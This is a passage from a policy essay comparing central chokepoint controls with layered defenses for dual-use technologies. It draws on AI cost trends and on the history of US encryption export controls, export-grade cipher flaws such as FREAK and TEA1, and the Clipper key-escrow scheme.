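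Layers also lose strength if attackers can work on them one at a time. In the example, an attacker who has to get past all three layers at once needs 37 attempts on average. If he can buy a copy of each defense, practise on it and keep what he learns, he needs about ten, because the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. This is a common problem in computer security, since anyone can buy the software that protects a company.

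Even so, the layers would have to fail together about 56 percent of the time to let through as many people as the copyable gate. On average, a shared flaw does much less harm to the layers than a leak does to the gate.

### When one success is too many

These averages treat ten small harms as equal to one harm ten times as large, which is reasonable for card fraud. For an engineered pandemic, the important number is the chance that anyone succeeds at all, which the table also gives. In the table's last two rows, the gate stands in front of the layers, so an attacker has to get past both.

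| Defense | Average successes in 200 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, not copyable | 2 | 87% |
| Gate, copyable | 114 | 87% |
| Three independent layers | 5.4 | Over 99% |
| Three layers, all failing together 10% of the time | 25 | Over 99% |
| Gate then independent layers, not copyable | 0.054 | 5% |
| Gate then independent layers, copyable | 3 | 79% |

Whether the technology can be copied doesn't change the gate's chance of at least one breach, because copying only matters after the first breach. The gate does better than the layers on this measure, but it still leaves an 87 percent chance of ruin. The same arithmetic applies to missile defense. Wilkening describes an American goal of being 95 percent sure of destroying at least 19 of 20 incoming warheads, and calculates that this would leave a one in three chance of at least one warhead getting through.

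Combining the gate and the layers does much better than either alone. If the technology is not copyable, the average number of successes falls to 0.054, and the chance of any success falls to about 5 percent. If it is copyable, the layers cut the average from 114 to about 3, but the chance of at least one success falls only from 87 to 79 percent, because once the gate breaks, the layers have to stop everyone who comes afterwards. The combination would help a society that fears many moderate harms a great deal, but a society that fears a single catastrophe, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, would still be in grave danger.

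The number of attempts matters as much as the quality of the defenses. If the technology is copyable, the gate lets through fewer people on average than the layers only when there are four or fewer attempts. With 2,000 attempts, the gate would let through about 1,901 people and the layers 54. If only ten people tried, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 percent for the gate and 24 percent for the layers, so a gate can be the better choice against a rare and terrible threat. Anything that discourages people from trying, such as a good chance of arrest, therefore helps both strategies.

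The example assumes that somebody builds the layers, although each defender may prefer to leave the expense to others. It also favors the gate by fixing its strength at 99 percent, since attackers learn from one another's attempts. It includes no figure for coercion. To do as well on average as the three layers, the gate for a copyable technology would have to stop about 99.97 percent of attempts. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 percent, it could let through only about one attempt in 20,000. A controller could try to reach these levels by demanding more documents, watching more customers and refusing anyone it had doubts about.

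## Why coercion and brittleness might grow together

Tightening a gate makes it more coercive, but may not make it much safer. Some critics suspect that the two problems are connected, and that a control often becomes harsher because it is losing its effect. Pieced together from several writers, their argument has four premises:

1. The controlled technology becomes cheaper to make or copy.
2. Keeping the same level of control then means watching more people.
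3. A single control point attracts attackers, and officials or owners who want to use it for other ends.
4. Reliance on the control crowds out other defenses and hides early signs of failure.

The conclusion is that control becomes more intrusive as it becomes less effective, and then fails suddenly. Falling costs and wider surveillance would explain the growing intrusion, but by themselves they erode control only slowly, which gives people time to notice. A sudden failure needs another cause, such as a theft from the control point or years of neglecting every other defense.

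### Falling costs

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a simple model of how AI becomes cheaper. A developer's investment i buys f_h(i) computing operations, and a training method turns those operations into performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Engineers keep improving both f_h and f_a, so any fixed level of performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

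Their figures for image recognition show how fast the cost of training can fall. Machine-learning chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, while better methods halved the operations needed about every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost every six and a half months, a drop of about 160-fold in four years. The actual fall was slightly larger. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

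Running a finished model has become cheap too. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The practical lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Someone also has to publish such a model first, but in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January.

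To show how this affects a control, Toner imagines engineers who keep finding ways to build a nuclear bomb from less uranium, at lower enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Nuclear engineers have found no such shortcut, so the first premise is not true of every dual-use technology. It fits knowledge and software much better than it fits scarce materials. A controller can therefore guard inputs that stay scarce, such as the laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA that Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling.

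A control can be useless from the start if it targets the wrong input. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a rule that covered only the largest training runs would miss them.

### Who has to be watched

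Suppose a dangerous capability first appeared in a model that cost $100 million to train, and the cost of training a model with that capability then fell at the same rate as for image recognition. It would be about $8 million after two years, $620,000 after four and $49,000 after six. A regulator that began by watching a few companies would end up watching anyone who could spend that much. Costs may fall at a different rate for other kinds of AI, but any steady fall would eventually have the same effect.

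Toner calls this kind of goal a fixed-capability target. The controller wants to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it. A frontier target concerns only the most advanced systems at any given time. The number of people a regulator has to watch grows quickly for a fixed capability, but it can stay small at the frontier because the best models keep getting more expensive. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

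Whether a control is workable can therefore depend on its purpose. Toner thinks export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from putting eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. So the second premise is false for frontier targets, at least while there are few leading developers.

However, most of the harms that worry supporters of nonproliferation depend on a fixed level of capability. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. Monitoring the most advanced models helps for a while, because dangerous capabilities usually appear there first. Later, defenders might use the newest models to protect people against older ones, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a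 weaker one.

A government also doesn't have to keep the same level of control as costs fall. It can accept some leakage or give up, as the United States eventually did with most of its restrictions on encryption. But governments sometimes expand their powers instead. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their Knight Institute essay that the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI. The second premise is best read as a warning about what happens when a government refuses to loosen its control.

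### One point to attack or misuse

A control point becomes more attractive to thieves as it protects more. Someone who stole a leading AI model's parameters would get in one theft what its developer spent a fortune to create. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try.

People who lawfully hold a control point can also find new uses for it, as the US Treasury did with SWIFT's payment records. More recently, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite this as a precedent for cloud companies shutting down dangerous AI services, but it also shows that these companies can use the same power to shut down a forum.

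A controller may also start to favor its friends. In June 2026, the US government restricted powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Given the reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the government, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suspect in *The Next Mythos Moments* that good relations mattered at least as much as safety standards in getting approval. They also worry that intelligence agencies might take over such reviews and conduct them in secret, leaving companies and the public little chance to challenge a decision.

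Splitting authority is a good defense against theft. Cryptographers can divide a key into five shares so that any three reconstruct it. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing each share, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting three or more is less than 1 percent, compared with 10 percent if one person held the whole key. As with layered defenses, a shared weakness reduces this protection. If there is also a 2 percent chance that one flaw exposes all five holders, the chance of losing the key rises to nearly 3 percent.

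Splitting a key protects much less against misuse by a government that can order every holder to cooperate. Published standards, outside auditors and a right of appeal are more relevant there, because they make it harder to use a control for a new purpose unnoticed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to write its evaluation standards before the next crisis, partly for this reason. A single control point therefore attracts attack and misuse, but how much harm results depends on its design. It can also be easier to guard than a thousand small ones.

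### What a central controller cannot see

*Anticipation Versus Resilience*, by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, contrasts two ways of seeking safety. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers, as when a government bans the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, because people are bad at prediction.

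Wildavsky defended this view after the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas in 1979. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, he argued that guarding against every conceivable risk makes accidents rarer but makes the remaining ones more likely to be catastrophic. He reasoned that by the time one happens, society has concentrated its response in a few large organizations, which tend to react in the same way, late and wrongly. It has also used up resources on prevention that it would need to recover. This is almost a definition of brittle protection, but he gave no measurements to support it.

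The people in charge may not notice the danger growing. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how, from about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured woods by the timber they could sell. Their successors planted forests to suit the measurements, with a single species in straight rows, all the same age, and no underbrush. The first crop of Norway spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that foresters around the world copied the method. Later crops were much poorer, and production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

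The first trees had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and the foresters' tables left the soil out. The damage took about a century to show clearly. Foresters then had to intervene more and more to keep the simplified forest going. They added fertilizers and insecticides, put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees they had removed, and had schoolchildren look after ant colonies.

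A control on technology can likewise depend on a high price. While the technology is expensive, few people can get it whether or not the law forbids it, and officials may credit their licences for an effect of the price. They can count the applications they refuse and the shipments they seize, but not the copies people make elsewhere.

Harsh controls can also discourage people from reporting problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a company that discovers dangerous biological capabilities in its next model, with no law requiring it to tell the government. The company's executives may keep quiet if officials have just banned another company's model, and the government would lose time to prepare.

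Scott's forest is better evidence of hidden decline than of sudden collapse, because the losses built up over generations. Scott did not oppose all planning. In his account, the worst disasters combined this kind of simplification with overconfidence in rational design, an authoritarian state and a public too weak to resist. Many licensing systems simplify what they regulate without meeting the other three conditions.

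Wildavsky also conceded that anticipation is better if people know what danger is coming, when it will come and what to do about it, and then act on that knowledge. Nuclear inspectors come fairly close to this, since they know which material to look for and roughly how much makes a bomb. Nobody can say as precisely which AI capability will be dangerous or when it will appear. Even so, Wildavsky wanted society to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and an engineered pandemic is surely one of them.

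The sociologist James Short reviewed Wildavsky's book *Searching for Safety* in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) and thought that Wildavsky took his preference for resilience too far. Short argued that better health came partly from governments that monitored hazards in advance. Some damage may be impossible to recover from, so nobody would get to learn from it. The people harmed by an error are also often not the ones who gain from the experiment.

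The idea that central control crowds out other defenses has another weakness. Restricting a few companies costs the government little money, so central control would compete with other defenses mostly for attention and political will. And if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that governments neglect resilience because it is hard to organize, the neglect might be just as bad without central control.

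### Making use of a delay

A temporary control can even help other defenses by giving people time to build them. Toner's proposal for AI depends on this. She accepts that more capable AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that somebody will attempt them, but she proposes preparing during the adaptation buffer, which she counts from when people can foresee the capability.

Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. For example, they can keep the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. To forecast capabilities, some AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner concluded from such results in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

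She would spend the time training the operators of power and water systems, putting the best models into widely used defensive software, developing vaccines, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as examples rather than expert advice. Many do not involve AI, and local governments or startups could do some of the work without waiting for an international agreement.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) compares the danger that a published model creates with the danger that society can absorb at the time. The same model could therefore be unacceptable in January and acceptable in June if hospitals and software companies had improved their defenses in between. If they had done nothing, the delay would only have postponed the harm.

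The time defenders need depends on the threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that companies such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a private version of Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, to find and fix flaws in their own software. A few weeks may have been enough for them. Developing vaccines and building stockpiles take far longer, so a four-month gap between closed and open-weight models offers little protection against biological threats unless the work starts well before the model exists.

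Toner doesn't think the buffer will always be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive together. Under her approach, a control that holds for two years and then collapses succeeds if defenders used that time to prepare, but fails badly if everyone relied on it to last.

### Harsh controls for hard problems

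Governments may save their harshest central controls for problems that were already hard to solve. Such controls would then fail often even if harshness did no damage. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards, mainly because doctors send the sickest people there.

This explanation is plausible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that a government without skilled staff or prepared standards will only be able to respond to a crisis with a crackdown. The same lack of preparation would leave the country exposed if the crackdown failed. Scott observes that war, revolution and economic depression lead to emergency powers, and almost any policy is likely to go wrong under those conditions.

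The four premises already contain part of this explanation. As a technology becomes cheaper, controlling it becomes both more intrusive and less effective, so harshness and failure have a common cause and neither has to produce the other. Only the claims about attack, misuse and neglected defenses imply that central control itself is at fault. If those claims are right, loosening a control and investing elsewhere could make people safer. But if the problem was simply hard, loosening the control might only remove a weak protection, and distributed defense might do badly too.

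The history of a control can help to tell the two explanations apart. If officials tightened the rules only after people had begun to evade them, the harshness was probably a response to failure. If the control broke because someone stole a key or bribed an official, the control point was probably the weakness, whereas a rival who built the technology independently would have done so under almost any rules. If the control crowded out other defenses, spending on them should have fallen after it began. If a strict central control over something scarce has worked for decades, strictness alone does not make controls fail.

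Cases also need to be chosen carefully. Scott set out to explain schemes that failed, and Short calls Wildavsky's examples selective. Controls that work get less attention than controls that collapse, so a list of famous failures is weak evidence of how often controls fail.

The best evidence would come from comparing two countries that faced the same technology at the same time, where one had stricter rules for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a court decision. Even this comparison is difficult when the technology can be copied, because a leak in the country with looser rules also supplies people in the stricter one.

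## Export controls on cryptography

For about fifty years, the United States used export controls to limit the spread of encryption. American companies dominated the world market for computers and software, so control over their exports gave officials a chokepoint on much of the world's supply.

A cipher's key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and anyone who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 65,000 times as many.

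### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, hardly anyone but governments bought cryptographic equipment, and the State Department put all of it on its list of munitions. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on what to allow. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this process suited commerce badly. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a business would wait even for a major computer system, and manufacturers who sold through dealers did not always know who the final customer was.

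Most dual-use goods other than cryptography needed export approval only from the Commerce Department. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress ordered, compares these rules with those for cryptography.

| | Munitions (State Department) | Dual-use goods (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
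| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Must officials consider whether foreign firms sell the same thing? | No | Yes |
| Can a judge review the decision? | No | Yes |

After talking to senior officials, the Council concluded that the controls had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to eavesdrop, and they wanted more time to adapt. The second was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies that wanted to export had to show officials what they were making.

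The rules had exceptions. Banks could get strong encryption for moving money, and foreign offices of American firms could usually get a licence for their own use. But officials also claimed control over some products that contained no encryption, if buyers could plug in their own encryption module.

### From 40 bits to any length

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made an agreement with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick export approval. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

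Forty-bit keys soon proved too weak. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched this in January 1996 with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

The NSA had also made a concession, because its equipment had to select which intercepted messages to record in a fraction of a second and could not do so if finding the key took days. Diffie and Landau argue that even 40-bit encryption would have seriously obstructed eavesdropping if a few percent of the world's traffic had used it.

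In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, so many people expected little to change. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a successor to the government's failed Clipper chip. Key recovery would have kept a spare key for investigators. In September 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits.

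Congress was losing patience with the controls, and in 1999 a bill to loosen them passed all five House committees that had a say in it. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced in September that the administration would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this let the government keep the discretion that a new law would have taken away.

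The new rules came out on January 14, 2000. Companies could sell "retail" encryption products abroad with keys of any length after a single government review, and could ship after thirty days if they heard nothing. Anyone could post free source code, the human-readable form of a program, as long as they notified the government. In July, after the European Union freed its own trade in encryption, the United States stopped requiring licences for exports to EU members and several other countries.

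The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists controls that remained: review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Products for protecting large communications networks, which were the main target of American eavesdropping, did not count as retail.

### Research, software and speech

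The government had first tried to control ideas. In the 1970s, academics began publishing work on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that an NSA employee then warned a professional society that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application, but later lifted it.

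The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said publicly that others worried the government had too much power over cryptographic work but that his concern was "that the government has too little." *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) recounts that the Justice Department concluded in 1980 that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers before publishing them. Researchers had submitted 25 papers by 1982, and the agency asked for very few changes in later years.

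Software was harder to separate from ideas. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released an email program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies soon reached users abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that Zimmermann spent three years under suspicion.

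Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the publication, and the grand jury dropped the case without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision, since a prosecutor would have had to explain why the same program was a weapon on a disk but protected speech on paper.

In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

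As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish his own cipher online, and he argued that making him get a licence first violated his freedom of speech. He won in a federal district court and then, in 1999, in the appeals court that covers California. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could hear the case. The government then issued new export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein later challenged the new rules too, and in 2003 a judge dismissed the case because the government had made no concrete threat to enforce them against him.

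Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the web for a course on computers and the law. He lost at first, but in April 2000 the federal appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court did not decide whether the licensing system was constitutional. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules, and the government avoided a final judgment on its controls. The ruling still stands, but it binds only the federal courts of four states, and the Supreme Court has never taken up the question.

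### Products made abroad

A second group of critics counted foreign products, arguing that if customers could buy strong encryption in Germany or Israel, an American ban would cost American companies sales without denying anyone the technology. The security company Trusted Information Systems began keeping a list of encryption products from around the world in 1993, and by December 1997 the list included 656 foreign products from 29 countries.

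Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the list of foreign products in June 1999. They posted a call for information on mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than about a year and a half earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit American standard. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Brokat, a German company, started by offering German banks stronger encryption than American browsers could provide, and had since won half of the European market for internet banking.

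Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, noted that officials first said no foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, said those products were no good. He pointed out that ten of the fifteen designs submitted for the next US government encryption standard had come from abroad. In 2000 the government chose one of these, a Belgian design.

An industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the 1999 survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. The National Research Council's look at a few foreign products gave officials some support. The Council read manuals and brochures and found serious flaws. One British product, for example, let users choose a one-character password. But the Council saw no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

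More importantly, the Council noted that most products on the list were separate security programs that a user had to find, install and learn. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. People who badly wanted encryption could get it, but most people used the software that came with their computer, which was usually American.

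### Why the controls worked for so long

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, conclude that export control "proved remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", inside the United States as well as outside it. They think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, which does not fit the usual picture of a brittle control.

No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but the export rules discouraged companies from offering it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building two versions of a product meant paying twice for support and marketing, and foreign customers could see that theirs was the weaker one. Security was also a supporting feature that few customers would pay much extra for, so companies tended to build one exportable product and sell it everywhere.

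The National Research Council reported that Netscape offered its web browser in two versions, a boxed one with strong encryption and a weaker one that anyone could download. Most Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. The Council also reported that Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but often would not bother to. The FBI told the Council that export controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

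A loss of privacy thus counted as a success for the controls, so their opponents had some reason to stress how well the controls worked. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition that wanted the controls abolished, called them the most powerful obstacle to the free flow of encryption. It also found that few countries had strong controls on domestic use, so border restrictions mattered most.

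None of these sources measured how much encryption people would have used without the controls. The Council was unsure how much the controls had limited its use, because Americans who were free to use strong encryption rarely did so either. Many companies and customers did not think much about security. The Council's best guess was that indifference and export rules both played a part. Still, a company's decision to sell a weaker product at home because of an export rule is direct evidence that the rule had an effect.

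This is also the clearest evidence so far that a central control can crowd out other defenses. Encryption is a distributed defense because each computer protects its own messages, and the government pushed companies to weaken it on millions of machines.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Engineers in the 1990s had to write "export-grade" encryption into the protocols that browsers and websites use to communicate securely. When a browser connected to a site, the two agreed on a cipher that both supported, so an American site could still serve a foreign browser that had only weak encryption. The rules changed in 2000, but much of the software kept the weak option.

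In March 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. Bugs in many popular browsers let an attacker who could intercept a connection force it down to export-grade encryption, even when both sides supported something stronger. The export-grade keys were 512 bits long, the limit officials had set for public-key encryption, which needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same strength. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent about $100 to break a key used by the NSA's website. This let them alter what visitors saw but gave them no access to the agency's network.

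Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, measured how many sites were at risk by testing every secure web server at a public internet address each day. On March 3, 36.7 percent of the servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade keys. A later scan found only 6.5 percent, but among the million most popular sites the share fell only slightly, from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), a security study, found that a server used by the Australian state's online voting site accepted the weak keys. Researchers had announced the flaw less than two weeks before the election started.

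Within a year, researchers found two more flaws of the same kind, Logjam and DROWN. After more than a year of scans, Adrian (2016) reported in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that 2 percent of trusted servers were still vulnerable to FREAK, 1 percent to Logjam and 16 percent to DROWN. DROWN had affected 33 percent when researchers announced it, and it was harder to fix because operators had to find old software, sometimes on other machines.

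The scans measured exposure, and the harm was probably much smaller. David Adrian told Threatpost (2016) that probably nobody had exploited any of the three flaws, except perhaps governments in the case of FREAK. The export rules were not the only cause. Programmers had also made mistakes, and site operators had left obsolete options switched on for fifteen years. But the mistakes would have done much less damage if the software had contained no weak ciphers to fall back on.

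Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that about half of the sites they sampled outside the big hosting companies still offered at least one outdated cipher. That category is much broader than export-grade encryption, so the finding shows only that websites are slow to drop old ciphers.

In the late 1990s the European standards body ETSI commissioned a cipher called GEA-1 to protect data on second-generation mobile networks, and required that companies be able to export it under the restrictions of the time. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Beierle, Derbez and colleagues showed that its 64-bit keys provided only 40 bits of security. They concluded that the weakness was very unlikely to have arisen by chance and that the designers had hidden it on purpose. ETSI replied that it had followed export control regulations that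 limited the cipher's strength. Phone makers were supposed to drop GEA-1 from 2013, but the researchers found it in models that Apple and Samsung had released as late as 2018.

Police forces, railways, power grids and pipelines in many countries use radios built to another ETSI standard, TETRA. One of its ciphers, TEA1, has an 80-bit key. In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, revealed that the cipher shrinks this key to 32 bits before using it, which is short enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key. ETSI had kept the design secret, so most buyers had no way to know this.

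The researchers called this a backdoor, but ETSI rejected the word, saying that export control rules had determined the strength of the encryption and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's committee on TETRA, said that a 32-bit key had still provided security in 1995, though it no longer did. His claim about 1995 is hard to accept. A 32-bit key has 256 times fewer possible values than a 40-bit one, so if each guess took about as long, the computers that Doligez used that year would have needed about 45 minutes.

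GEA-1 and TEA1 were European standards, so American rules alone do not explain them. They show the same policy at work elsewhere, but they were more dangerous because their weakness was hidden. American companies disclosed that their encryption was 40-bit, so a careful customer could decide not to trust it. A railway that bought TEA1 as an 80-bit cipher had no reason to add a second layer of protection.

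### How coercive the controls were

The controls had all three features of what Kapoor and Narayanan call an extraordinary intervention: they were precautionary, they burdened companies that had harmed nobody, and they largely bypassed ordinary lawmaking. Congress had passed the underlying export laws, but officials decided what went on the munitions list and what key length to allow. The conditions for 40-bit exports appeared in a State Department newsletter, and officials could change them without asking for public comment.

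Applicants who were refused an export licence had almost no way to appeal. The National Research Council found that the reasons for a refusal could be so highly classified that officials could not legally tell the applicant, and no independent body could reverse the decision. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had assured it that approval would be a formality. Until 1996, Americans needed a temporary licence to travel abroad with encryption software on their laptops, and the government took two years to finish the simple rule that exempted them.

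Few people were penalized, and no American had to use weak encryption within the United States. Most users lost some security without dealing with an official or knowing it. Companies mainly lost sales. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 projection by the Economic Strategy Institute of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, though it was made during a campaign against the controls.

In their reach and lack of appeal, the controls came fairly close to authoritarian control, but courts, journalists and Congress could oppose them openly, and the opposition eventually won. The controls also loosened over time, whereas the argument that coercion and brittleness grow together predicts that a failing control will tighten. The State Department began to relax its licensing in 1983. Foley describes a 1998 chart by three policy scholars that shows export rules easing slowly while proposals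 for new laws swung wildly in both directions. Officials did seek new powers over encryption in the 1990s, mainly through proposals for spare keys, but most of these proposals failed.

### How brittle the controls were

PGP shows that copying alone did not break export controls. From 1991, anyone abroad could get strong encryption for free. In the example of the copyable gate, a leak like this lets every later attempt succeed, yet eight years later officials still thought the rules were worth defending.

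The NSA could hope to keep most of the world's messages unencrypted, even though it could not keep encryption from a major power, which would design its own, or from a determined criminal who downloaded PGP. The export controls were porous, but they only had to shape what ordinary products did by default, so they could tolerate many leaks. Controls on dangerous AI models, which aim to stop a few determined attackers, could tolerate far fewer.

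The control also failed in stages, not through a theft or leak at a single point. Officials raised the permitted key length from 40 bits to 56 and then removed the limit. Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the control's end. The internet created a demand for encryption, and volunteers around the world wrote free software that no single company controlled. European governments became less cooperative after reports that the United States and its allies were intercepting commercial communications. The US military wanted to buy commercial products, but the export rules had left their encryption too weak for military use.

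The controls succeeded for forty years, then failed in less than ten. They had depended on American dominance of the market and on customers who hardly cared about encryption, and officials could control neither. Officials could easily have mistaken the public's indifference for the effect of their licences. When online shopping gave people a reason to care about encryption, the policy lost most of its support within a few years.

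Export controls left behind products that were much more brittle than the policy itself. Thousands of websites run by unconnected people all accepted the same kind of weak key, and radios in many countries shared one shortened cipher. The export rules had built common-mode failures into defenses that should have been independent. In 2000 officials could change the rules with a single announcement, but they could not recall the software.

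### The intelligence value

The controls may have helped the NSA a great deal. Supporters told the National Research Council that much of the traffic the agency intercepted around the world was unencrypted, and that American products were so dominant that restricting their export was bound to slow the use of encryption everywhere. The Council agreed that the effect was "nontrivial". If intercepted messages helped prevent wars or terrorist attacks, this was a real benefit.

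Outsiders cannot estimate the intelligence benefit of the controls. The messages and the decisions they influenced are secret, and agencies have good reason to hide both successes and failures. Even someone with full access would have to guess how much traffic people would have encrypted under looser rules. The Commerce Department formally determined that the control achieved its purpose of denying exports that would be contrary to national security, but this means only that officials refused the licences they wanted to refuse. The Economic Strategy Institute claimed that the controls had no discernible impact on national security, but it had no access to the secret evidence.

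The best available judgment comes from the Council's panel, which had access to some of the classified information. Thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances, and many had worked for the government. In 1996 the panel concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended that the government loosen its export controls gradually without abolishing them. This suggests that the panel saw some value in the controls, but not enough to justify the existing rules.

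After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Officials who knew how useful the old controls had been did not ask to have them back, though they may have thought it was too late because strong encryption was by then in ordinary products worldwide.

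## Key escrow and wiretap interfaces

Export controls kept encryption weak, whereas key escrow allows strong encryption but lets the government hold or obtain a spare copy of the key. Only the people in a conversation, and officials with a court order, should be able to read it. Phone companies give police similar access through wiretap interfaces, which are network functions that copy a suspect's calls to investigators. Both add a central control point to a defense that would otherwise be distributed.

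### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own permanent 80-bit key, U. The government would split U into two strings, K₁ and K₂, by choosing K₁ at random and computing K₂ = U ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One federal agency would keep K₁ and another K₂. Neither string alone revealed anything about U, but K₁ ⊕ K₂ equaled U.

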